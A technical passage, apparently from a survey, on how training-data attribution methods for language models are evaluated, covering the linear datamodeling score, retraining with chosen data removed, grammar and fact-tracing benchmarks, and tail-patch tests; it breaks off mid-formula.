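A model with one parameter and two training steps illustrates the procedure. The parameter θ starts at 0, the gradient for a number x is θ − x, and the learning rate is 0.5. A step on 6 moves θ to 3, and then a step on 2 moves it to 2.5. The query is the number 3, on which the trained model has a squared error of 0.25.

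At the end, the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the parameter is 2 × (2.5 − 3) = −1. The second step moved the parameter by −0.5, so the derivative with respect to the weight of the 2 is (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5. That step also halved the effect of any earlier change, so the derivative with respect to the parameter before it is −0.5. The first step moved the parameter by 3, so the derivative with respect to the weight of the 6 is (−0.5) × 3 = −1.5. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, which flips the signs, so the loss should rise by 1.5 without the 6 and fall by 0.5 without the 2.

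It actually rises by 3.75 and falls by 0.25. The derivatives are exact, but removing one of two training examples is far from a tiny change. Removing one of thousands is much closer to a tiny change.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on about 300,000 instructions and answers. They removed a random 1 per cent of the examples at a time and predicted the loss on 32 exam questions. The LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The figure depends on several features of the test:

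- **The seed is fixed.** This removes the random variation between runs. TRAK and EK-FAC do not follow the course of this particular run, and part of their failure here comes from that difference in target.
- **Training is smooth.** Ilyas and Engstrom added a constant to the optimiser's update rule to keep the derivatives from growing out of control. Another remedy they suggest is to treat the state after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the examples from those steps receive no credit for what they taught the model.
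- **The removals are small and random.** In all three of their test settings, the LDS fell as they removed more, up to 20 per cent.
- **Only fine-tuning data receive scores.** Gemma's pretraining corpus was the same in every run.

The calculation also has to be redone from scratch for every query, and each one takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. For 32 queries, that is roughly the compute of 100 to 160 training runs.

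### Covering many queries with fewer passes

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by running each backward pass on a mixture of queries. This works because the derivative of a weighted sum of measurements is the weighted sum of their derivatives. After 50 passes with different mixtures, their methods estimate the scores for 500 queries as combinations of the 50 results. An additional forward pass for each mixture provides the information needed to choose the best combination.

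They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters, pretrained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it on 2,048 further chunks of text and predicted its loss on the single token after a held-out chunk. For the ground truth, they retrained 300 models with a random 1 or 5 per cent of the data removed, keeping every other random choice fixed.

| Method | Backward passes for 500 queries | LDS, 1 per cent removed | LDS, 5 per cent removed |
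|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.393 | 0.395 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Exact scores for 50 queries only | 50 | 0.268 | 0.270 |

MAGE chooses mixtures that reproduce the full table of scores with the smallest total squared error, while SPELL gives every query equal importance. The two methods differ greatly because the queries' sensitivity to the training data varies by more than seven orders of magnitude. An average LDS can completely hide the resulting gap between the most and least sensitive queries. With 300 passes for 600 queries, MAGE had an LDS of 1.00 on the most sensitive quarter of the queries and 0.43 on the least sensitive quarter, while SPELL had 0.86 and 0.69.

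Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier from scratch, where MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of the training data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. They had fine-tuned the language model for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate. The two settings differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the expectation that a model responds almost linearly to changes in its data when fine-tuning is short and uses a low learning rate.

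### Subset size, random seeds and tuning

Chen and colleagues derived a result that clarifies what the share of removed data does to the score. Let aᵢ be the true effect of example i and âᵢ its estimate, and suppose that effects add up exactly. If each random subset leaves out a share p of n examples, then the covariance between the true and the estimated sums is

c · Σᵢ (âᵢ − average of â)(aᵢ − average of a), with c = p(1 − p) · n/(n − 1)

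The same factor c appears in the variances of both sums, so it cancels in the Pearson correlation. The correlation over subsets therefore equals the correlation between the two lists of individual scores, whatever share of the data is removed. If the LDS changes with subset size by more than chance would explain, the cause must be noise or non-additive effects.

Removing more data weakens one of these two causes and strengthens the other. The spread of the true sums is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is about five times as large when half the data is removed as when 1 per cent is. Random variation between seeds therefore obscures the effects of small removals more easily, which is why tests with varying seeds tend to use halves. But larger removals also take the model further from the one whose gradients the method used, and make interactions between documents matter more.

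Averaging several runs per subset also helps. If the noise in a single run has nine times the variance of the true differences between subsets, averaging five runs per subset, the number Li and colleagues used, would raise a perfect method's correlation from 0.32 to 0.60.

The number of subsets also limits precision. With 100 subsets, the correlation for a single query has a standard deviation of about 0.1 from chance alone. All queries share the same subsets, so averaging over hundreds of them reduces this error less than averaging over independent measurements would. Li and colleagues report margins of about ±0.012 from resampling the queries, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of subsets. Heo and colleagues included that uncertainty by resampling the subsets instead.

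A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On GPT-2, LoGra scored 0.137 when it shrank the input and output of each layer by a factor of 32, 0.214 with a factor of 16, and 0.312 with a factor of 8. STRIDE's score on the smallest nanochat model fell from 0.158 to 0.086 when it read activations from an early layer instead of a late one. It fell to 0.096 without the term in its training objective that encourages effects to add up, as the LDS assumes they do. Dagli and colleagues compared these variants on the same models they used for their main results and put the best variant in the main table, so its score may be slightly too high.

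Li and colleagues used different damping for LoGra and for their own method, and they changed the rule again in their published code because the new one was more stable. A fair comparison would tune every method equally. But tuning with the LDS requires retrained models, which attribution is supposed to make unnecessary, and the best settings for GPT-2 may work poorly on a model that is too expensive to retrain.

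### Sums over many documents and the top of the ranking

People who use attribution to explain an output usually look at the ten or twenty highest-ranked documents. The LDS adds up scores for thousands of documents, so a method can do well on the LDS but identify the top documents poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose one of 10,000 documents has an effect of 10 on the query, while the effects of the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A method that scores the other documents perfectly but gives this one a zero has a correlation of √(9,999/10,099), or 0.995, with the true effects. A method that scores this document correctly and gives all the others zero has a correlation of about 0.10. Chen and colleagues' result implies that the LDS would be close to these values if effects were additive. The second method would still be more useful for finding where an answer came from.

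STRIDE's results suggest that such a gap may occur in practice. Dagli and colleagues trained the nanochat models for an extra step on the top 10, 20 or 50 examples for a query, then compared the change in log probability with the change from training on random examples. Across the four models, the difference exceeded 0.01 in only one of twelve comparisons, and in two it had the wrong sign. By this measure, the top-ranked examples from the method with the highest LDS in this setting were hardly more useful than random ones.

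Among gradient methods, the two abilities seem to be more closely correlated. On GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, which depend only on the top-ranked examples. Representation similarity was the main exception. Heo and colleagues compared 28 versions of gradient-based attribution and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a version's LDS and how well it reproduced the top 20 examples of EK-FAC. Most of these versions approximate the same formula with different amounts of compression, so better compression should improve the whole ranking at once. The pattern may not hold for methods that work on other principles.

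A separate test is whether attribution scores predict the effect of removing a single example. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on a task with 1,024 examples, removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and repeated each comparison with 50 seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, so the scores carry some information about individual examples. Because the removed examples were chosen at random, few of them can have been among the most influential for a given query.

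### Why most results concern fine-tuning

Retraining hundreds of times is practical only if each run is short. In the TinyStories experiment, fine-tuning processed 4,096 sequences, counting repetitions, while pretraining the same model processed 1.79 million. Testing the pretraining data with the same number of retrained models would have taken more than 400 times as much training. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, both Li and colleagues and Heo and colleagues did not retrain and used substitutes for the LDS instead.

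Attribution is also easier for fine-tuning than for pretraining. All the retrained models start from the same pretrained parameters, so differences in initialization do not add to the differences between them. A short run changes the parameters less, which makes linear estimates more accurate. MAGIC's near-perfect scores on language models all come from short fine-tuning runs, so they do not establish how well the same calculation would predict the effects of pretraining data.

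The experiments that trained language models from scratch gave lower scores. LoGra reached 0.312 on GPT-2-small, which was trained on a corpus of about 119 million tokens, and between 0.11 and 0.13 on the nanochat models, which were trained on billions. The two studies also differ in data, subsets, queries and settings, so the drop cannot be attributed to scale alone.

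## Language models retrained without chosen data

Retraining on random subsets tests a ranking as a whole. Researchers remove chosen data to test whether the highest-ranked examples matter, or whether they include the data that taught the model something. In a top-k removal test, they delete the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how much worse the model does on the query. In a filtering test, they delete every sentence that has a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, retrain, and confirm that the model no longer learns it. They then check whether attribution on the original model ranks the deleted sentences highly.

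Both designs remove many examples at once because a single example may leave no detectable trace. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2-small models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Early in training, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, loss on the passage was about 0.04 lower in models that had seen it than in models that had seen a different passage in its place. At the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, Speck and Shepard detected no difference for either of the two passages they compared. For one of them, however, the experiment could only have detected a difference of 0.079 or more, so even the original advantage could have persisted undetected.

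### Removing the highest-ranked examples

Heo and colleagues ran a top-k removal test on GPT-2. They divided WikiText-2 into blocks of 512 tokens and ranked the training blocks by their total influence on 50 validation blocks. They then removed between 50 and 300 of the top blocks and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the rest, with five seeds for each removal. Removing the blocks chosen by their one-bit method raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the validation blocks more than removing those chosen by rival compression methods. The one-bit method had also beaten these rivals on the LDS, so it did better both at the top of the ranking and across the ranking as a whole. Because the blocks were ranked by their total influence on 50 ordinary passages, the test doesn't show how well the method would trace one particular output.

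Researchers have applied the same test to documents that state facts, training data filtered for safety, and the training pictures of diffusion models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues applied it to grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five reference models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia, varying only the random initial parameters. Their queries came from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The boy hurt herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

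Accuracy has no useful gradient, because it changes only when the model switches from one sentence to the other. Dai and colleagues therefore used a smooth measurement. If m is the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss on the pair is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of m multiplied by −σ(−m). The multiplier is 0.5 in size for a pair with a margin of zero and about 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so pairs with margins near zero count for much more than pairs with large positive margins. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues averaged the loss over 307 to 462 pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then scored every training sentence with EK-FAC, adjusting for the size of the sentence's gradient much as TrackStar does.

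For each phenomenon, a hand-written filter identified the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself. Dai and colleagues treated the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, as indirect evidence. They removed these sentences, kept the direct evidence, and retrained from the same initial parameters with the same data order. For comparison, they retrained other models without 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency, or without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as closest in vocabulary to the queries. Training the 270 retrained models and five reference models took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, and computing the influence scores took 190 hours on smaller processors.

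Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones did, for every phenomenon and every reference model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected with BM25 lowered accuracy by at most two points more than random removal did for all but one phenomenon, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's, so the influential sentences were not simply good training data in general.

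The largest drops in accuracy are the hardest to interpret. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55 per cent to 6 per cent. A model with no preference would get about half the pairs right, so the retrained models preferred the ungrammatical sentence almost every time. Dai and colleagues suggest that the removal may only have shifted the models' preferences among BLiMP's sentence templates where the reference models had not learned a phenomenon well. But accuracy also fell where the reference models had learned the rule. For agreement between words like "this" or "those" and their nouns, accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent, while random removal left it at 94.2.

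The experiment gives strong evidence that EK-FAC finds sentences a small model depends on. It does not test whether the scores predict the size of the effect. It also does not compare EK-FAC with any other gradient method, so gradient similarity might have worked equally well.

### Why removing direct evidence did less

Five phenomena had enough direct evidence for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 sentences of it. In all five, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs. The shares in the second column follow from the corpus size and how often each filter matches.

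| Phenomenon | Share of direct evidence removed | After random removal | After direct removal | After indirect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 13% | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 21% | 93.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least" | 34% | 72.5 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
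| Passive verbs | 57% | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 87% | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |

Compared with random removal, the loss from removing direct evidence ranges from 0.1 to 7.4 points, and it is larger wherever a larger share was removed. The remaining sentences probably taught the construction well enough in most cases. Dai and colleagues also chose the two groups differently. They took the indirect evidence from the top of the influence ranking but sampled the direct evidence at random from everything that matched the filter. A fairer comparison would remove the most influential sentences of each kind.

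Removing all the direct evidence for a construction does not always prevent a model from learning it either. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes Filtered Corpus Training, which removes every sentence with a given construction and compares a model trained on the rest with one trained on everything. If the two perform about equally well, the first model must have learned the construction from other sentences. Dai and colleagues used the same 15 phenomena as an earlier study of this kind, in which complete removal generally had modest effects. In their own rankings, direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

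### A removal test that failed in fine-tuning

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a much less favourable result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the examples predicted to most encourage or discourage this behaviour, 2.5 per cent of the data in each case. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and was not reliably more effective than doing the same to random examples.

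Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the answers to decline them. The models became much more likely to decline, and the effect was larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. The ranking therefore helped identify which examples to change. However, rewriting adds new training content, so this result does not confirm an estimate of what removing the examples would do.

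Several differences from the grammar experiment could explain the contrast. Dai and colleagues attributed a preference between two sentences and then tested the same preference on similar pairs. Luo and colleagues attributed the log probability of given answers but measured whether the models declined in the answers they generated, which is a less direct link. Their models could also have learned to decline during pretraining, which the deletions did not affect. Removal worked better when Jiao and colleagues used fine-tuning data that contained deliberately corrupted facts. Deleting the ten top-ranked examples for each entity reduced the resulting false answers more when attribution methods chose the examples than when baselines did.

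### Removing a property and searching for it

Sindlinger and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting from data that they knew to be responsible for an ability. They studied four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, in three steps:

1. Isolate. A filter divides the corpus into sentences that have the property and sentences that don't.
2. Verify. One model trains on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the property. Only queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong go on to the next step.
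3. Recover. An attribution method ranks training sentences for each of these queries, and the researchers count how many of the top ten have the property.

The researchers trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For the tests on facts, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The factual queries came from BEAR, a benchmark in which the model picks the right answer, such as the country a city belongs to, from a list. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings of the query.

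The ranking uses a contrast between the two sentences of a minimal pair. If s⁺ is the correct sentence, s⁻ the incorrect one and I(z, s) the influence of training sentence z on s, then

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

A training sentence about boys or injuries should influence "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so subtracting one influence from the other removes most of it. What remains should relate to the choice of pronoun. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-questions and facts, but considerably worse results for reflexives and words like "anymore". Someone tracing an ordinary output has no incorrect counterpart to subtract, so they could not expect results as good as those obtained with subtraction for reflexives and words like "anymore".

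The next table covers the models trained on the most data. Its last column gives the best result among gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (the simpler version of EK-FAC).

| Property | Queries right only with the data | Queries right only without the data | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 1 | 86% (K-FAC) |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation or similar | 33 | 1 | 51% (K-FAC) |
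| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 49 | 50% (K-FAC) |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 354 | 103 | 30% (K-FAC) |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 52 | 30 | 35% (TrackStar) |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 | 26% (TrackStar) |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and came close to TrackStar on facts. Gradient similarity was generally the weakest, although it found 37 per cent on the wh-questions, compared with 15 per cent for TrackStar.

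The middle columns suggest that verification was less reliable for some properties than for others. If answers changed between the two models only by chance, for example because they saw the data in different orders, about as many queries would switch in one direction as in the other. In that case, 158 of the 261 verified Wikipedia facts could have passed by chance, but almost none of the "there" queries could. Precision is also lowest for the three properties with the highest proportion of reversals. Reversals could also have a cause other than chance. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that removing sentences about Warsaw makes it a weaker wrong answer to questions about other capitals, so the retrained model can correctly answer "Prague" where the original model did not.

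Few facts were usable. Of BEAR's 7,731 facts, only 601 had both entities appearing together in at least ten sentences of Common Corpus, and 3,221 did so in Wikipedia. The full models had learned about a fifth of these, and the models retrained on filtered data still knew many of those.

### BM25 and the meaning of a hit

BM25 found reflexives with 100 per cent precision, more than three times that of the best gradient method. It matched K-FAC on wh-questions and did worse on everything else. The reflexive task is easy for a word search because the two sentences of a pair differ in a single pronoun, so BM25 only has to search for that pronoun, and the filter counts every sentence containing a reflexive as having the property. A sentence can therefore count as a hit without having taught the model anything about grammar. The same doubt applies to K-FAC, since 96 per cent of its reflexive hits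 contained the same pronoun as the query.

Contrasting a correct sentence with an incorrect one puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 matches on "France" and gives no weight to "Paris". BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

The factual score also counts some relevant sentences as misses. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that mention both entities and, for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, sentences that mention only one, but the score counts only sentences with both as hits. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned a single entity, and some of these were among the sentences whose deletion had made the model lose the fact. Others look more like errors, since about 22 per cent of the top ten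 were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight.

### Errors or indirect evidence

When a highly ranked sentence lacks the property, the method may have made a mistake, or the model may have learned from a related construction. Sindlinger and colleagues checked K-FAC's top ten for partial cues, such as the pronoun in "The boy hurt his knee", which refers back to the subject but is not reflexive. They found such cues in most of the grammatical misses, but they did not remove these sentences and retrain, so resemblance is their only evidence that the sentences are relevant.

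Dai and colleagues removed such sentences, and accuracy fell. This is the best evidence that a ranking full of apparent misses can be right. The result applies to the 60,000 sentences as a group, and many of them may have no effect individually. The sentences also seem structurally related to the queries, since they met parts of the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random group.

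The filter determines which training sentences count as direct evidence. Both studies used the same BLiMP test for reflexives, with sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". Dai and colleagues counted a training sentence as direct evidence only if its subject contained a relative clause, as in this example. About 0.01 per cent of their corpus qualified. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which examines what language models can learn without direct examples, requires at least two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive. That filter matched 0.067 per cent of its corpus. "The boy hurt himself" is direct evidence under Sindlinger and colleagues' broader definition, but indirect evidence under the other two.

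This helps explain why the studies' results for reflexives seem to conflict. Among the 100 most influential sentences in Dai and colleagues' ranking, 1.4 per cent were direct evidence, compared with 30 per cent of the top ten in Sindlinger and colleagues' test. But "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which Dai and colleagues give as an example of indirect evidence, would count as a hit under the broader filter. For existential "there", where both filters require the construction to appear with a quantifier, the figures are 90 and 86 per cent, despite different corpora and ways of ranking.

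Removal also has different effects partly because the filters differ. Deleting every reflexive reduced accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent in the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. A filter that deletes only the rare construction in the test leaves simpler reflexives from which a model can generalise. Some of the evidence that Dai and colleagues count as indirect is in fact direct. "Those products" shows agreement between "those" and a plural noun as plainly as any example in the benchmark, but the filter missed it because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how common such cases were.

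A filter can miss true cases and also catch false ones. In a hand-checked sample of 100 candidate sentences per phenomenon, Sindlinger and colleagues' filter for existential "there" caught 78 per cent of the true cases, and 93 per cent of what it caught was correct. For wh-questions, both figures were 62 per cent. When an attribution method correctly ranks a true case highly but the filter missed that case, the method's measured precision falls.

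### Seeds, samples and repeated exposure

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one full model for each amount of data, so the table's precision figures don't show how much results vary between seeds. Dai and colleagues used five sets of initial parameters but a single data order. When Sindlinger and colleagues changed the scoring rule for verification by dividing each sentence's log probability by its length, the best precision rose from 30 to 46 per cent for reflexives. It fell from 51 to 28 per cent for words like "anymore", for which only eight queries were left. The ranking of the methods did not change.

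Neither study covers a large model. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest had 356 million parameters, and they scored a sample of five million sentences from corpora of 146 million and 196 million. For grammar, they kept the proportion of sentences with the property the same as in the full corpus. For facts, they included every sentence supporting a fact, so these sentences made up a share of the sample roughly 30 to 40 times as large as their share of the training data. They would be harder to find in the full corpus, so the sampling probably inflated the 35 and 26 per cent figures.

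Dai and colleagues scored their whole corpus, but their models had trained on it 14 to 17 times by the time the researchers measured influence and tested the effect of removal. Each deleted sentence therefore had many chances to affect the model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained for a single pass, as did Speck and Shepard, who found that the effect of one early exposure faded.

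## Tracing facts to documents that state them

Removal tests require retraining the model, which is too expensive for large models. Fact tracing avoids retraining by using labels as the ground truth. Researchers choose a fact, such as the country that Carleton College is in, and label every document that states it. An attribution method then ranks the documents for that fact and does well if the labelled ones come first. The test works for models of any size, provided researchers have enough computing power to calculate the gradients. But a document that states the fact counts as correct even if the model learned nothing from it.

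### How to score a ranking

Precision is the share of the top k documents that state the fact. Recall is the share of all the documents stating the fact that appear in the top k. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first document that states the fact, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over all queries Q:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q)

Suppose four documents state a fact, and a method places two of them in its top ten, at positions 2 and 7. Its precision is 2/10, its recall is 2/4 and its reciprocal rank is 1/2. If the first correct documents for two other queries are at positions 1 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the three queries is (0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. The MRR depends only on the position of the first correct document for each query, so it would be the same if the document at position 7 were at position 7,000.

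### FTRACE-TREX

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced this task and a dataset for it, FTRACE-TREX, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They started from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts that an older dataset, T-REx, had semi-automatically annotated with the facts they state. They hid the subject or object of a fact in each sentence to make about 1.56 million training examples, in which the model fills the gap. The 31,479 queries are template sentences stating facts from T-REx, also with a gap. A training sentence counts as correct if it is annotated with the queried fact.

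The model, mT5-base, had already been trained on Wikipedia during pretraining. To find facts that it learned during fine-tuning, Akyürek and colleagues kept only queries for which the right answer was missing from the model's top three answers before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. Scoring every training example with gradients would have taken too long, so for each query they ranked a small pool containing all the correct examples, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Using a small pool makes the task easier for every method except BM25, because the pool still includes the wrong examples that BM25 ranks highest. A method that does worse than BM25 on this pool would therefore also do worse on the full dataset.

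BM25 had an MRR of 0.78. The best version of TracIn reached 0.62, representation similarity 0.64, and a combination of the two 0.68. The gap was smaller for recall in the top ten, at 0.61 for BM25 and 0.58 for TracIn. Representation similarity worked best on the output of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the network combines them, so like BM25 it was mostly comparing vocabulary. TracIn did worse with checkpoints from fine-tuning (0.49) than from pretraining (0.62). Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation, in which the gradients shrink once the model has learned an answer and leave little for TracIn to detect.

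BM25 also benefits because a query and a sentence stating the same fact usually share names. In a companion dataset of invented facts, Akyürek and colleagues gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn then had a perfect MRR, while BM25 had an MRR of 0.88. Jiao and colleagues removed the overlap by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On a model with eight billion parameters, gradient similarity and representation similarity each recovered 63 per cent of the supporting documents in their top 50, while BM25 recovered 31 per cent. A method can therefore beat BM25 on this task without using gradients.

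### Retraining without the labelled documents

Park and colleagues repeated the FTRACE-TREX test with mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They then checked whether the model had learned from the labelled examples. For 50 facts that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning, they removed either all the labelled examples or the 500 examples that TRAK or BM25 ranked highest for each fact, and fine-tuned again. Removing TRAK's examples reduced accuracy by 34 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the labelled ones.

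The models could therefore still answer most of the questions after all the examples labelled as stating the answer were removed from their training data. Some labels may be missing, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. A model can also combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it can learn a pattern from a sentence about Bulgarians and use it to call a person from Korea "Korean". mT5 may also have partly learned a fact from Wikipedia during pretraining, in which case fine-tuning may only have had to teach it how to answer that type of question.

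Yu and colleagues reran the experiment in 2026 and changed two things that had made the original hard to interpret. Park and colleagues had removed different numbers of examples for different methods, whereas Yu and colleagues removed 11,522 for every method. Park and colleagues had also chosen facts that the model got right, so they measured the loss from a starting accuracy of 100 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that a model retrained on all the data with a new seed answered only about 86 per cent of such facts correctly. If the same was true in the original experiment, the change of seed alone could have caused the losses of 10 and 12 per cent. The rerun instead used models retrained on the full data for comparison.

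| Examples removed | Accuracy lost, Park and colleagues | Number removed | Accuracy lost, Yu and colleagues | Share of labelled examples among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 34 points | 17,914 | 8 points | 13% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | – | – | 30 points | 17% |
| Top-ranked by gradient similarity | – | – | 7 points | 8% |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 10 points | 18,146 | 15 points | 76% |
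| All labelled | 12 points | 10,780 | 9 points | 100% |

The last two columns show the rerun. TRAK's advantage disappeared, perhaps because Yu and colleagues used a single model, whereas Park and colleagues had averaged over several. The broader conclusion held, because EK-FAC's examples mattered about three times as much as the labelled examples, even though few of EK-FAC's were labelled.

A change to the loss made all three gradient methods more effective. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the gradients of two possible losses are related by

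∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

For a token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss, on the left, is therefore a hundredth of the gradient on the right. This is the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p from the scores of the training examples, the drop in accuracy grew to 40 points for TRAK, 44 for EK-FAC and 22 for gradient similarity.

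Removing the examples chosen by the improved EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by 15 points on facts outside the 50 but of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. Removing the labelled examples lowered it by 1 point. Accuracy on other types of fact hardly changed. The model evidently learned from the top-ranked examples how to answer a type of question, as well as the specific answers.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

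Chang and colleagues moved the task from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters for two passes over C4. As queries, they used 5,415 facts, sampled so that the number of passages containing both of a fact's entities ranged from a handful to hundreds of thousands.

Chang and colleagues ranked passages within each of two collections. One consists of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, with an average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact. These sentences were not necessarily in the training data, so finding them is only weak evidence of where the model learned a fact. The other is C4 itself, all 365 million passages. C4 has no labels, so a separate language model judged whether a passage supported the fact. When they checked 200 of its judgements by hand, 13 per cent of the positive ones and 11 per cent of the negative ones were wrong.

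The table gives results for the largest model. "Top ten" is the share of queries with at least one supporting text among the ten highest-ranked. Chang and colleagues call this share recall. Gecko is a general text encoder that does not use the model under study. The tail-patch scores measure, in percentage points, the effect of training the model further on the retrieved texts.

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Top ten | Tail-patch | C4: MRR | Top ten | Tail-patch |
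|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41 | 0.687 | 85% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79% | +0.31 | 0.636 | 83% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90 | 0.338 | 52% | +2.11 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| Labelled sentences | – | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |

TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in the top ten of 365 million candidates for about half the facts. Earlier tests had used far smaller pools. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with only 300 distractors per query, its MRR was 0.40, about what Park and colleagues had found. On the full set of sentences, it was 0.001. Chang and colleagues attributed this failure mostly to TRAK correcting for the model's confidence once per document instead of once per token, and not scaling gradients to equal length. On C4, a version of TrackStar without either the scaling or the curvature correction had an MRR of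 0.003. Restoring the scaling alone raised it to 0.252.

BM25 and Gecko were still clearly better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. TrackStar's retrieval improved with model size and further training. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more capable models rely more on documents that state a fact.

### One extra training step

Chang and colleagues could not retrain an eight-billion-parameter model without the retrieved passages, so they trained it a little further on them. They took the finished model, made a single training step on one retrieved passage with the settings from pretraining, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this from the same starting point for each of the top k passages. For a query with prompt x and answer y, the tail-patch score is

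(1/k) Σᵢ [p(y | x; θᵢ) − p(y | x; θ)]

where θ stands for the finished model's parameters and θᵢ for the parameters after a step on passage i. The published scores use k = 10 and average over all queries.

The methods ranked in the opposite order on this measure. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's did, both on Wikipedia sentences and on C4. They also raised it more than the labelled sentences did, although those all state the fact. The result held when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts, and when they counted only the top one, three or five passages.

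The extra step is real training, so the score does show which passages move the finished model towards the answer. But gradient methods have an advantage in this test. If η is the learning rate and P is the rescaling applied by the optimiser, a step on a passage z changes the log probability of the answer by approximately

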